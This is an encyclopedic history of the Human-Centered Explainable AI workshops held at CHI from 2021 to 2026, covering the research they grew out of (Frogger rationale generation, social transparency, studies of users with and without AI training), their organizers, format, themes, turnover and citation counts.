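# The Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI) workshops: organizers, community and influence

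## Where human-centered explainable AI came from

The Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI) workshops are six yearly meetings, held from 2021 to 2026, on how to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. They take place at CHI, the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Upol Ehsan, a computer scientist who began this line of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has led them from the start. The workshops are part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to give people understandable information about what an AI system does and why. The organizers hold that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it and the setting in which that person works, and that showing how the model works internally is only part of explaining an AI system.

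A workshop at CHI is a smaller meeting that runs alongside the main program. Participants submit short position papers, present them and spend much of the remaining time in discussion. The organizers first write a proposal, which the conference publishes in a companion volume of "extended abstracts". In the proposal for the first workshop, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Mara and colleagues set out the problem, a list of guiding questions, the intended audience and a draft timetable. They wrote it before the event, so it is good evidence of what they intended but not of what took place.

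The 2021 proposal also sets out the main terms used in the workshop series. The organizers wrote that XAI had no agreed definition, though many researchers took explainability to mean that people can easily understand how a system works or why it made a decision. A growing part of the field produced post-hoc explanations, which justify a decision after the fact and need not describe how the model reached it. The organizers criticized what they called algorithm-centered XAI, in which machine learning researchers design explanations by their own intuition. Miller (2017) had already argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most XAI work relied on the researchers' own sense of a "good" explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied for decades how people explain things to each other.

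Ehsan describes how he came to this position in *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He divides the path into three "turns": to the machine, to the human and to the sociotechnical, meaning the mix of technology and social organization in which most AI systems operate.

### Rationale generation

The first turn began with the technical problem of making an AI agent think out loud in plain English. The agent played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of traffic and then hop across a river on floating logs. It had learned to play by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. An accurate explanation of any move would therefore be that it had the highest estimate, which helps a layperson very little.

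In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead designed a system to produce the sentence a human might have said after making the same move. They reasoned that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behavior and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet still manage to communicate. The sentences did not have to reflect the agent's real decision process, so the method is open to the objection that its plausible explanations may be unfaithful.

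To get training material, the researchers recorded 12 people who talked through their moves as they played. The players then matched their transcribed remarks to particular actions, which gave 225 pairs of an action and an explanation. That was too little to train a neural network, so the team wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences resembling the players' remarks. Each rule applied to a certain combination of the game state before the move, the move itself and the game state afterwards. The team turned these game states into strings of symbols, paired them with sentences, and trained an encoder-decoder network, the kind of model then common in machine translation, to translate the strings into English. The encoder compresses the input, and the decoder writes out the translation word by word.

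The network chose the right kind of sentence in 69 to 80 percent of the situations held back from training, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common kind would have scored 17 to 20 percent. Accuracy meant agreement with the researchers' grammar, so the figures show how often the remarks fitted the scene, not whether they matched the agent's reasons. In a second test, 53 people recruited online watched three robots perform the same task in the same way. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed the numbers behind its choices. The viewers were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers.

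The second turn, to the human, came with a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), in which Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained the network on people's own words. They built a version of *Frogger* that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone so the player could explain it. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text immediately or in a replay at the end. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves this way. The team then trained two versions of the generator. The "focused-view" version received only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, the same view the game-playing agent needed, while the "complete-view" version received the whole board. For a step to the right, the focused-view explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explanation gave a different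 reason, that a more central position would leave more time to react to traffic from either side.

Two user studies followed. In the first, 128 people, split into two equal groups, watched five short clips. Each clip paired a move with three rationales: one from the system, one drawn at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best human explanation. Participants rated every rationale on a five-point scale for four qualities:

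- whether it gave them confidence in the character's ability,
- whether it looked human-made,
- whether it justified the action,
- whether it helped them understand the behavior.

Both versions of the system did better than the random remarks on all four, and the hand-picked human explanations did better than both versions. Random remarks are easy to beat, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged, and beating them shows only that the output was not nonsense. Participants' written comments revealed more about what people look for. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign that a human had written the text, while others thought only a human could produce text without errors.

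In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions directly. For confidence in the agent, 48 preferred the complete view and 15 the focused view. The split was 46 to 17 for a robot explaining its own mistake, and 45 to 18 for one explaining a surprising action. People wanted detail because it let them form a picture of how the agent worked. But the complete view could mention parts of the board that the game-playing algorithm never considered, and the moves in the clips came from human players. The study therefore measured how people receive explanations, but could not measure whether the preferred ones gave them a correct picture of an agent. Each participant also encountered the system only once.

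### "Explainable to whom?"

The *Frogger* studies all assumed one person interacting with one machine. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Mark Riedl, who also worked at Georgia Tech, named the approach and argued that this assumption was too narrow. They started by asking who an AI should be explainable to, a question they thought the phrase "explainable AI" always leaves out. The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different things from an explanation, so nobody can specify a good one before knowing who will receive it.

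The second step of Ehsan and Riedl's argument concerns organizations. They imagined an engineer who must choose the size of the rented computers that run a company's online services. If the computers are too small, the services may crash, and if they are too large, the company wastes money. An AI system recommends a size and backs it with data on past usage, but the engineer answers to several teams for the result. Ehsan and Riedl left it to experiments to test whether a technical explanation would be enough to act on, or whether it would help to see that colleagues from those teams had endorsed the recommendation. They also claimed that an organization's culture strongly affects people's willingness to act on AI advice, citing their own work in progress but giving no data.

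To explain why XAI researchers had overlooked such matters, Ehsan and Riedl borrowed the idea of "critical technical practice" from the AI researcher Phil Agre's 1997 book, *Computation and Human Experience*. In this practice, people who build a technology examine their own field's assumptions as they build. They identify the central assumptions, notice what those assumptions push to the margins, move that neglected material to the center, and then build something that embodies it. Agre had used the method on the AI of his day, when researchers treated thinking as abstract computation and paid little attention to bodies and surroundings. Ehsan and Riedl applied it to XAI. In their account, the field's central assumption was that explainability is a property of the model, and researchers had neglected the person doing the interpreting. They suggested that the "ability" in "explainability"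 might lie partly with that person.

Drawing partly on their work with radiologists, Ehsan and Riedl described a hospital in which an AI system decides the order in which doctors read scans. A bad ordering can mean a late report or an overlooked emergency patient. Designers normally want explanations that make users accept the system's ordering. Ehsan and Riedl argued that, because no model is always right, some explanations should instead encourage reasonable doubt and give users room to disagree. To find out which kind of explanation is needed where, they proposed two established design methods. Participatory design gives future users a say at every stage, and value-sensitive design brings out what the different parties care about and where they conflict. They acknowledged that such work takes time and needs the cooperation of whole organizations.

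### The firewall case and social transparency

An example from Ehsan's essay best conveys the third turn. An unnamed technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls. People open firewall ports and forget to close them, and over time the open ports become a security risk. The system found these ports accurately and gave technical explanations for its advice, but the analysts hardly used it. The company hired Ehsan, assuming it needed better technical explanations.

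Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and then held design sessions with them. He found that the analysts, rather than the system, would suffer the consequences if they followed a bad recommendation. They also had no legitimate way to contest the advice, so the safest course was to ignore it. They wanted to know what colleagues, who ran the same risks, had done with similar recommendations. Ehsan and the company added a version of this record to the system, and he writes that engagement "shot through the roof". He gives no figures, and his account provides no way to separate the effect of the new feature from the effect of weeks or months of attention to the analysts' complaints. The case is persuasive as a diagnosis of why people might ignore an accurate and well-explained system, but it is weak evidence of how well the remedy worked.

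Ehsan called the remedy social transparency, which means showing users who did what with the AI's advice, when and why. *Expanding Explainability*, a paper Ehsan, Liao and colleagues presented at CHI in 2021, treated the idea more systematically. The researchers first held four design workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who arrived at the four elements of who, what, when and why. The researchers then built a mock-up of a sales tool and interviewed 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare.

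Each participant played a salesperson who had to quote a price for security software. The screen first showed the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, and the participant named a price and a level of confidence. The interviewer then revealed how colleagues had handled the tool's earlier recommendations, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer. After reading this, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10, and 24 people reported an increase. Participants ranked "what" and "why" almost equally high among the four elements, with "who" and "when" well behind.

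The interviews closely match the firewall case. One security analyst said that knowing a colleague had made a similar choice "distributes the risk". Several people said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more, because they had learned about circumstances the model could not take into account. The numbers are harder to interpret because no comparison group saw different comments, the scenario had no correct price, and the researchers had written the colleagues' comments. Prices were also much closer together after the reveal, which could reflect better information or imitation. Ehsan and colleagues described their findings as a formative first exploration of the idea rather than a test of its benefits.

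Participants raised the risk of groupthink, along with three others. A record of everyone's decisions could become a tool for surveillance or grow too long to read, and busy people such as cancer doctors might have no reason to contribute to it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) returns to social transparency because colleagues can record how they dealt with an AI system's output even when nobody can see inside the system.

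### People with and without an AI background

In their 2020 paper, Ehsan and Riedl had also asked whether people's training changes what they take from an explanation. Ehsan and six co-authors addressed this question in a 2021 preprint, "The Who in Explainable AI", and the final version, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), appeared at CHI. The study compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The two groups did not differ measurably in age or level of education.

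The experiment reused the three robots from the 2017 satisfaction test. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons in English, one announced its moves, and one displayed its Q-values, the estimates it used to choose its actions, without labeling them. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each one, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

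The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The AI students preferred it to the robot that announced its moves on every measure, while people without AI training clearly preferred it only for friendliness. The students found the robot that showed numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet judged it more intelligent. Many assumed that there was an algorithm behind the numbers and that they could use them to find faults if the robot failed. The numbers were Q-values, which show which action the agent rates highest but not why. The numbers also impressed people without AI training, some of whom took their own failure to understand them as a sign of superior intelligence. This group found an unplanned use for the plain announcements, which reassured them that the robot was doing what it said.

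The researchers used the numbers to represent "transparent" AI, in which people directly see the quantities that drive a decision. Unlabeled numbers are an extreme version of this, and one could fairly object that any competent designer would add labels. The participants also only watched videos and never had to act on what they saw, and students are an imperfect substitute for working engineers. Within those limits, the experiment is the most direct support for the human-centered argument. Real information from inside the system raised people's opinion of it without helping most of them understand it, and the effect was stronger among those with technical training.

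## The online workshops of 2021 to 2023

Ehsan and Riedl had done most of this research with a small circle of co-authors. They organized the first workshop, in May 2021, with six other researchers, of whom only Q. Vera Liao of IBM had worked with them on those studies. Thirteen people helped organize at least one of the three online workshops, and four of them (Ehsan, Riedl, Philipp Wintersberger and Andreas Riener) worked on all three.

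| Organizer | Field | Employer at the time | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upol Ehsan | Explainable AI | Georgia Tech | 2021–2023 |
| Mark Riedl | AI agents, storytelling | Georgia Tech | 2021–2023 |
| Philipp Wintersberger | Trust in automated driving | Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (2021), TU Wien (2022–2023) | 2021–2023 |
| Andreas Riener | Human-machine interaction | Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt | 2021–2023 |
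| Q. Vera Liao | Human-AI interaction | IBM Research (2021), Microsoft Research (2022) | 2021–2022 |
| Martina Mara | Psychology of robots | Johannes Kepler University Linz | 2021 |
| Marc Streit | Data visualization | Johannes Kepler University Linz | 2021 |
| Sandra Wachter | Law and ethics of AI | University of Oxford | 2021 |
| Elizabeth Anne Watkins | Sociology of organizations | Princeton University (2022), Intel Labs (2023) | 2022–2023 |
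| Carina Manger | Psychology, human factors | Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt | 2022–2023 |
| Hal Daumé III | Natural language processing | University of Maryland and Microsoft Research | 2022–2023 |
| Gonzalo Ramos | Interactive machine learning | Microsoft Research | 2023 |
| Justin Weisz | Human-AI collaboration | IBM Research | 2023 |

After Georgia Tech, the most consistently represented institution was Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria, where Riener ran the driving-simulator laboratories. Wintersberger also worked there, and he and Ehsan contributed equally to the 2021 proposal. In a 2020 study, Riener, Wintersberger and their colleagues asked potential passengers of automated cars to select the objects in a driving scene that an explanation should mention. The two also knew the older research on over-trust, in which pilots or drivers rely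 too much on an automated system. Ehsan and colleagues wanted XAI researchers to draw on that work in safety-critical settings.

Wachter brought a legal perspective. She had co-written a 2017 article on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different to change a decision. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, might learn what income would have been enough. Wachter left after the first year and no legal scholar replaced her, although the organizers devoted more and more of their lists of questions to accountability.

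Watkins, a sociologist, studied the often invisible work that people do to keep algorithmic systems running. The 2021 organizers had asked who needs an explanation, why and where. When she joined, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues added "when" in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the proposal for the 2022 workshop. They cited a study Watkins had co-written, in which doctors became more or less receptive to a model's estimates of disease risk depending on how stressed and tired they were. Most systems give an explanation with the decision or just after it. The organizers suggested that a doctor might want to look at the explanation twice, once during the working day and again later, with time to think.

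The number of organizers from industry laboratories grew over the three years. In 2021 only Liao worked for one. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues listed nine organizers for 2023, including Watkins, Ramos, Weisz and Daumé, who had posts at Intel, Microsoft or IBM. Weisz was new to the committee but had already worked on the sales-tool study of social transparency. All thirteen people who served as organizers over the three years had employers in North America or Europe, although every call for papers particularly invited people from the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

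### Attendance and submissions

The organizers planned the first workshop for about 30 participants and at most 40, not counting themselves. They posted the call for papers on the conference submission site EasyChair under the title *HCXAI2021*, with a deadline of March 26. Papers could be up to four pages long, and reviewers knew the authors' names. Submissions did not have to report finished research; literature reviews, work in progress and accounts from industry were welcome if they took a position people could argue about.

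More than 100 people from more than 14 countries attended the first workshop, Ehsan and colleagues reported the following year. The organizers had received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24. Participants came from public policy, machine learning, data visualization, psychology, law and design. They spent much of their time on how to evaluate explanations, what "human-centered" means in different settings, and design guidelines that would make AI systems accountable. These figures come from the organizers' proposal to CHI for a second workshop, so they had a reason to present the first one well. Even so, turnout was roughly three times what they had planned for, and generous counting is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

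The organizers have given no separate totals for 2022. When planning the third workshop, they reported over 220 participants, over 18 countries and over 110 submissions for the first two combined. Subtracting the 2021 figures leaves about 120 participants and 60 submissions for 2022, but the actual numbers could be higher or lower because all the reported figures are minimums. The combined total may also count people twice if they attended both workshops. The countries can't be subtracted because many were probably represented in both years. The second workshop was probably about as large as the first or somewhat larger, which fits the organizers' forecast of 100 to 125 participants. They forecast the same range for 2023.

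Publicity may explain part of the interest. The organizers advertised on the mailing lists of human-computer interaction and machine learning conferences, and by 2022 they had more than 60,000 Twitter followers between them.

### How a workshop ran

The organizers first planned two three-hour morning sessions, US Eastern time. From 2022 they planned sessions from 1 to 5 p.m. Eastern time on two consecutive days, because earlier participants had preferred that slot. Talks took place on Zoom and most of the discussion on Discord, a chat platform with separate channels for different conversations.

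The 2022 timetable is the most detailed. Two weeks before the event, participants would receive reading material and begin introducing themselves on Discord, because the organizers had found that strangers warm to each other slowly online. The first day would open with half an hour of introductions, followed by an hour with an invited speaker, 50 minutes of talks and 90 minutes of posters. About a third of the accepted papers would get a full presentation, and the rest would get a rapid one in the poster session. An optional "happy hour" would offer games such as a scavenger hunt in participants' own homes.

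The second day was mostly for discussion. A panel of experts from different disciplines would take the first 90 minutes, and participants would then split into groups of up to six for another 90. One of the exercises, "papers from the future", had been popular in 2021. Each group imagined a future problem or opportunity that explainable AI might present, wrote the title and abstract of a paper about it, and then had three minutes to present the idea. The organizers reported that the exercise had already led to collaborations and real papers, but did not name any. They also had groups invent news headlines from the near and far future.

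Tim Miller, who had urged XAI researchers to read the psychology of explanation, gave the keynote in 2021. The guest in 2022 was Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who had contributed to that literature and studies how people explain things and what they gain from doing so. Her session was a "fireside chat" instead of a lecture. The organizers liked the format because it drew the audience in and spared the guest from preparing a long talk. They planned to use it again in 2023, with 15 minutes of presentation and 45 of questions, and their shortlist of guests included people from philosophy and policy.

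In 2021 the paper sessions covered involving end users, designing explanations, and theory. In 2022 one session dealt with trust and cooperation, another with tailoring explanations to individuals, and a third with the harm explanations can do, including their use to manipulate people. For 2023 the organizers chose the theme "coming of age" and asked for work that would act on such findings, for example by designing systems that keep explanations from manipulating people.

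They also added a track called "The Sanities & Insanities of XAI" for videos of up to 90 seconds. It was open to science fiction, poetry and imaginary public service announcements. The organizers hoped to attract artists, activists and policymakers who would never write an academic paper. They suggested imagining what explainable AI would look like if the Global South had developed most of the world's AI. The workshop went ahead, since the next year's proposal, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024), counts its own meeting as the fourth in the series.

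### Why the organizers stayed online

The 2021 workshop was held online because the pandemic had turned CHI, planned for Yokohama, into a virtual event. In 2022 the conference returned to a physical venue, in New Orleans, but the workshop stayed online. Ehsan and colleagues explained that vaccines were unevenly distributed around the world, US borders were closed to some travelers, and many people would have struggled to get a visa or pay for the trip. They were also persuaded by AccessSIGCHI, a group that campaigns for accessibility in human-computer interaction, which favored fully virtual events because it considered hybrid ones a source of inequity.

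Religious holidays were another reason to meet online. By the organizers' count, CHI clashed with Ramadan and Eid three years in a row. An online workshop does not have to take place in the same week as the conference, so in 2022 the organizers held theirs after the holidays. By 2023 they also worried that more than 100 people might not fit into the rooms CHI could offer. CHI met in Hamburg that year and listed *Human-centered Explainable AI: Coming of Age* as one of three workshops open only to remote participants.

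The organizers credited the online format with strong attendance from the Global South in both of the first two years. That is plausible, but they published no breakdown by country. Registration and time zones also remained barriers. Every accepted paper needed at least one author to register for the workshop and for a day of the main conference. A session that ended at 5 p.m. in New York ended at 2:30 a.m. in India, so the afternoon slot suited the Americas, Europe and much of Africa far better than Asia.

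The organizers dealt with such problems mainly through recordings. Speakers with a poor connection could submit a recorded talk in advance, and anyone who missed a session could watch it afterwards. Zoom's automatic transcription, which participants had praised, helped people who found it hard to follow speech. While planning the 2023 workshop, the organizers reported that no technical problem had so far kept a participant from attending fully.

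### The website and the Discord server

From the start, the organizers intended the workshop's website to archive all the position papers and recorded sessions. By the time of the second proposal, it held the keynote, panel discussion, paper presentations and downloadable proceedings from 2021, according to Ehsan and colleagues. A year later, they wrote that it also held the material from 2022. The organizers meant the archive to help newcomers find the community and perhaps join the next workshop.

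People kept talking on the Discord server between workshops. Participants could discuss a talk there without filling up the Zoom chat, and speakers liked continuing the conversation after their time ran out. The organizers gave participants, speakers, panelists and themselves different permissions, and they set up a virtual registration desk to check that people had signed up before letting them into the workshop's channels. They called the community "thriving" and said it had led to joint research, though they gave no figures for membership or activity.

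### A journal issue and a possible conference

The most concrete result of the first workshop was a special issue of *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. The journal had accepted the idea by the time the organizers wrote their 2022 proposal. Styliani Kleanthous of the Open University of Cyprus published the call for papers, *TiiS Special Issue on Human-centered Explainable AI* (Kleanthous, 2022), on January 28. The six guest editors were Kleanthous; Ehsan, Liao and Riedl from the workshop committee; Alison Smith-Renner of Dataminr; and Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research. Wintersberger sat on the editorial program committee.

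The editors wanted research on explanations that suit different groups of users, help people act (for instance by showing them when and how to challenge a decision), and help measure whether a system is fair, safe and reliable. Authors could expand a conference paper if at least 30 percent of the expanded version was new. Submissions were due on February 21, 2022, months before the second workshop, so only the 2021 workshop could have contributed to the issue if the editors kept to that date.

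They hoped to publish in December 2022, but the journal devoted that issue largely to highlights from another conference. The most likely match is the December 2023 issue. The University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* lists eleven papers in it, nearly all about explanations. One is about designing explainable AI for clinical decisions together with its users, one about how people experience automated insulin delivery, and one about whether explanations affect non-experts' trust in a medical system. Miller co-wrote another, on explanations that direct people towards an action. None of the workshop organizers co-wrote any of the eleven. The list does not label the issue as a special issue, and it shows no introduction by guest editors, although it shows one for several other issues, so the identification rests on subject and timing.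 It is also unclear how many of the papers began at the workshop.

In the 2022 proposal, the organizers also wrote that they would explore turning the workshop into its own conference if enough participants were interested. Their model was FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which they traced back to workshops under the name FAT*. In 2023 they planned to ask participants whether the community should have its own conference and how to run one that met all its members' needs. A separate conference would have needed its own registration system, publicity and place in the academic calendar, which a workshop gets from its host. The series remained at CHI, and in the abstract for the 2026 meeting, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the organizers still called it a CHI workshop, their sixth.

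## The workshops of 2024 to 2026 and the citation record

Because the series stayed at CHI, the conference's rules forced it to give up its fully online format in 2024. In *Workshops* (2023), a guide for prospective organizers, CHI 2024 asked for plans for an in-person or hybrid meeting and ruled out two-day workshops. The conference chairs would also set the date. The HCXAI organizers could therefore no longer spread the program over two afternoons or wait until after the religious holidays.

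### Large language models, 2024

CHI 2024's list of accepted workshops, published in December 2023, describes the fourth HCXAI workshop as a one-day hybrid event in Honolulu on Sunday, May 12. The time difference made remote attendance difficult for many people, since a 9 a.m. start in Hawaii is 9 p.m. in Germany and 12:30 a.m. the next day in India.

The theme was large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The organizers asked whether "opening the black box" was still a realistic goal for these models, and how well the assumptions of earlier XAI research applied to them. They wanted the same practical results as in 2023: frameworks for analysis, design guidelines, evaluation methods that work across settings, and principles for accountability. The repetition suggests that the third workshop had not settled these matters.

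Two of the eight organizers were new. Sunnie S. Y. Kim of Princeton University had worked with Watkins on a 2023 study of how explanations can support people who use AI, and Niels van Berkel was from Aalborg University in Denmark. Weisz, Ramos and Daumé had left. Weisz probably left because CHI allowed each person to sign only one workshop proposal that year, and he was an organizer of another workshop, on how people and AI systems form ideas of each other's minds. Liao, who had left HCXAI after 2022, helped run a workshop on evaluating and auditing LLMs that took place on the same day as HCXAI in 2024 and 2025.

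Two position papers from 2024 show how differently participants used the human-centered approach. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) described an attempt to add explanations to an AI tool that classifies source code for cybersecurity analysts. The researchers tried popular methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the result. Analysts with little AI expertise struggled to interpret the scores, although the methods are often promoted as suitable for non-technical users. The explanations also came after the decision and covered one small piece of code at a time, which was little help to analysts working under time pressure. They needed a broader, simpler explanation that interrupted them as little as possible.

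This preliminary case study covered a single tool, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But its findings are consistent with Ehsan's firewall case in that security analysts may get little from a technically sound explanation. Suh and colleagues looked for a different remedy, a better summary of the model's output rather than a record of coworkers' decisions, and suggested that LLMs might help write the summary.

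In *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) proposed adding a fifth question to the who, what, when and why of social transparency, about the social roles that designers and users assign to an LLM. An LLM can play almost any role, and a user may assign it one its designers never intended. For example, someone in distress might treat a general chatbot as a therapist. Ferrario and colleagues warned that such mistakes could lead to unwarranted trust, emotional manipulation and dangerous behavior.

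The proposal shifts the focus of social transparency from what colleagues did with the AI's advice to what people think the system is. Ferrario and colleagues made a conceptual argument and did not test whether answering the new question would correct anyone's impression. A user who relies on a chatbot for comfort, for example, might read a notice about its intended role and keep relying on it.

### Civic AI, hallucinations and audits, 2025

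The fifth workshop was scheduled for Saturday, April 26, 2025, in Yokohama. The organizers chose four subjects, which CHI 2025 set out in its list of workshops (2024):

- giving the public a part in making civic AI systems explainable,
- using explainability benchmarks to deal with hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact,
- connecting HCXAI with responsible AI practice, algorithmic auditing and public policy,
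- representing the Global South better in work on explainable AI.

Only the second is mainly about how a model behaves. The others are about institutions and who has a say in them. They differ greatly from the *Frogger* studies but are close to the accountability questions the organizers had been adding since 2021.

Saiph Savage of Northeastern University and Nina Hubig of IT:U, a new Austrian university, joined the committee. Weisz returned after CHI had raised the limit to two proposals per person. Riedl, an organizer for the first four years, was no longer listed. Ehsan had moved from Georgia Tech to Northeastern and Harvard. The proposal, *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), again appeared in the conference's extended abstracts.

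The fourth subject fit poorly with the conference's rules. HCXAI's organizers had credited the online format with bringing in people from the Global South, but CHI 2025 banned fully remote workshops in its guide, *Workshops*. Workshop organizers could add a hybrid session if they brought the equipment. The venue would supply a projector, a microphone and wifi. CHI's list does not specify whether HCXAI added one. All eight HCXAI organizers worked for institutions in the United States, Germany or Austria.

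CHI's selection process provides some outside judgment of the series. CHI had accepted between 25 and 47 percent of workshop proposals in earlier years, and it accepted the HCXAI proposal every year. The chairs decide with advice from a jury, and they consider a workshop's likely appeal to attendees as well as its quality. Ehsan was one of the 32 jurors for 2025. The guide does not cover how CHI handled jurors' own proposals, so that year's acceptance is slightly weaker evidence than the others.

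### AI agents, 2026

For the sixth workshop, the organizers turned to AI agents, systems that plan several steps and use tools to carry out a task. In the workshop list it published in late 2025, CHI 2026 scheduled the event for Monday, April 13, in Barcelona, with two 90-minute sessions separated by a 45-minute break. The two sessions together were less than half as long as the time planned for talks and discussion in 2022. The list has no timetable of talks and does not show whether people could attend remotely. In its call for proposals, CHI 2026 asked organizers whether they wanted one session or two, and no longer required a plan for in-person or hybrid attendance.

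The organizers argued that agents undermine a basic assumption of XAI, that a system produces one output and somebody then explains it. An agent makes a plan, uses tools that have effects in the real world and may coordinate with other systems. For example, an agent asked to clean up a company's customer records might merge two accounts, which changes a bill, which triggers an email to the customer. A user who has to approve the first step needs to know what could follow from it and how risky that is. The organizers added that users need to understand why an agent takes so long to respond.

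This means that much of the explanation has to come before the agent acts. In 2022 the organizers had suggested that doctors take a second look after work, but with an agent that may be too late. The organizers admitted that even their own expanded frameworks had difficulty meeting these demands. They also said that developers, as well as users, need explanations, although the series had begun as a criticism of XAI that developers designed to suit themselves.

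In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper for the Barcelona workshop, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) applied the psychology of information-seeking to explanations. The organizers' questions about who needs an explanation, why, where and when do not cover whether that person will look for one. Beretta and Rinzivillo connected this gap with cognitive biases, AI agents and human-machine teams. The problem is more pressing with agents, because a long task contains many steps that a system could explain, and a person will want to read about only a few. Better explanations alone will not help people if they tend to skip the ones that would have changed their minds.

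By 2026 the HCXAI workshop was one of several at CHI on related topics. CHI accepted 69 workshops that year, up from 41 in 2025, and four others had AI agents in their titles. One of these, on "agentic automation experiences", dealt with how workers can tell which of several cooperating agents is responsible for a result. Another workshop was about human oversight of AI systems. The HCXAI organizers, who five years earlier had needed to persuade people that explanation was a problem for human-computer interaction, were now competing for participants with other organizers who took that for granted.

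Neither the organizers' abstracts nor CHI's lists include attendance or submission figures for 2024, 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the series kept the large audience of its online years once it had to meet in person. CHI reserved the right to cancel any 2024 workshop with fewer than ten paying participants and set the same minimum for in-person registrations in 2025, but meeting that minimum would not show that the audience had stayed large.

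### Turnover among the organizers

| Year | Organizers | Joined or returned | Left since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | First committee | – |
| 2022 | 8 | Watkins, Manger, Daumé | Mara, Streit, Wachter |
| 2023 | 9 | Ramos, Weisz | Liao |
| 2024 | 8 | Kim, van Berkel | Ramos, Weisz, Daumé |
| 2025 | 8 | Hubig, Savage, Weisz | Kim, van Berkel, Riedl |
| 2026 | 6 | Alabdulkarim, Holstein, Lee | Watkins, Wintersberger, Manger, Hubig, Savage |

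Seventeen people signed the five proposals of 2021 to 2025, and only Ehsan, Wintersberger and Riener signed all five. The 2026 committee added three new organizers, for a total of 20, but did not include Wintersberger, so only Ehsan and Riener have organized all six workshops. Eleven of the 20 served for a single year.

Five of the eight organizers from 2025 did not return in 2026; no earlier committee had lost more than three. The newcomers were Amal Alabdulkarim of Georgia Tech, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University and Min Kyung Lee of the University of Texas at Austin. Riener was now the only organizer based outside the United States. Four organizers had held company posts in 2023, compared with one in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026. This turnover brings in new expertise, but it also means that the continuity of the series depends heavily on Ehsan.

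### Citations and downloads

OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, had recorded 97 citations of the 2021 proposal by August 2026, roughly 18 a year, and 107 of the 2022 proposal by July, roughly 25 a year. Both were cited most in 2024. The decline since then may mean that interest was fading or that authors had begun to cite the newer proposals instead. The 2024 proposal had 23 citations, and its yearly count was still rising. Workshop proposals report no experiments, so people who cite them are presumably citing the general argument or pointing to the community.

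Citation counts also vary by database. A university library page stored in April 2026 lists 11 citations for the 2024 proposal by Ehsan and colleagues in Scopus, a commercial index, less than half the OpenAlex figure. The two counts are a few months apart, but much of the gap probably comes from coverage. Scopus selects the journals and proceedings it includes, while OpenAlex also includes preprints and other material from online archives.

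By February 10, 2025, nine months after publication, the ACM had recorded 969 downloads and two citations of the 2024 proposal by Ehsan and colleagues. Downloads averaged about 25 a week overall and 22 a week over the last six weeks, so demand had hardly fallen since the workshop. A download does not prove that anyone read the paper, and one person can download it several times.

The OpenAlex citation counts for 2021, 2022 and 2024 total 227, but the number of separate citing papers must be lower. The 2024 proposal, for example, cites all three of its predecessors and so adds one to the count of each. These are also self-citations, and seven of the 24 works in its reference list have Ehsan as first author. Organizers of a series have good reason to mention its earlier meetings, but those citations are not evidence of influence on other people.

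The totals also have a more serious gap in the other direction, because they reflect little of the work that participants brought to the workshops. CHI publishes only the proposal from each workshop. Position papers appear on the workshop's website or in a preprint archive, if their authors put them there, and citations of them do not count towards the proposal. Some are also hard to index. Beretta and Rinzivillo's paper still has the publisher's template text in places, so its suggested reference is dated 2018, eight years before the workshop, and its identification number consists of placeholder letters. An index that relied on those details could give the paper the wrong date or fail to connect it with papers that cite it.

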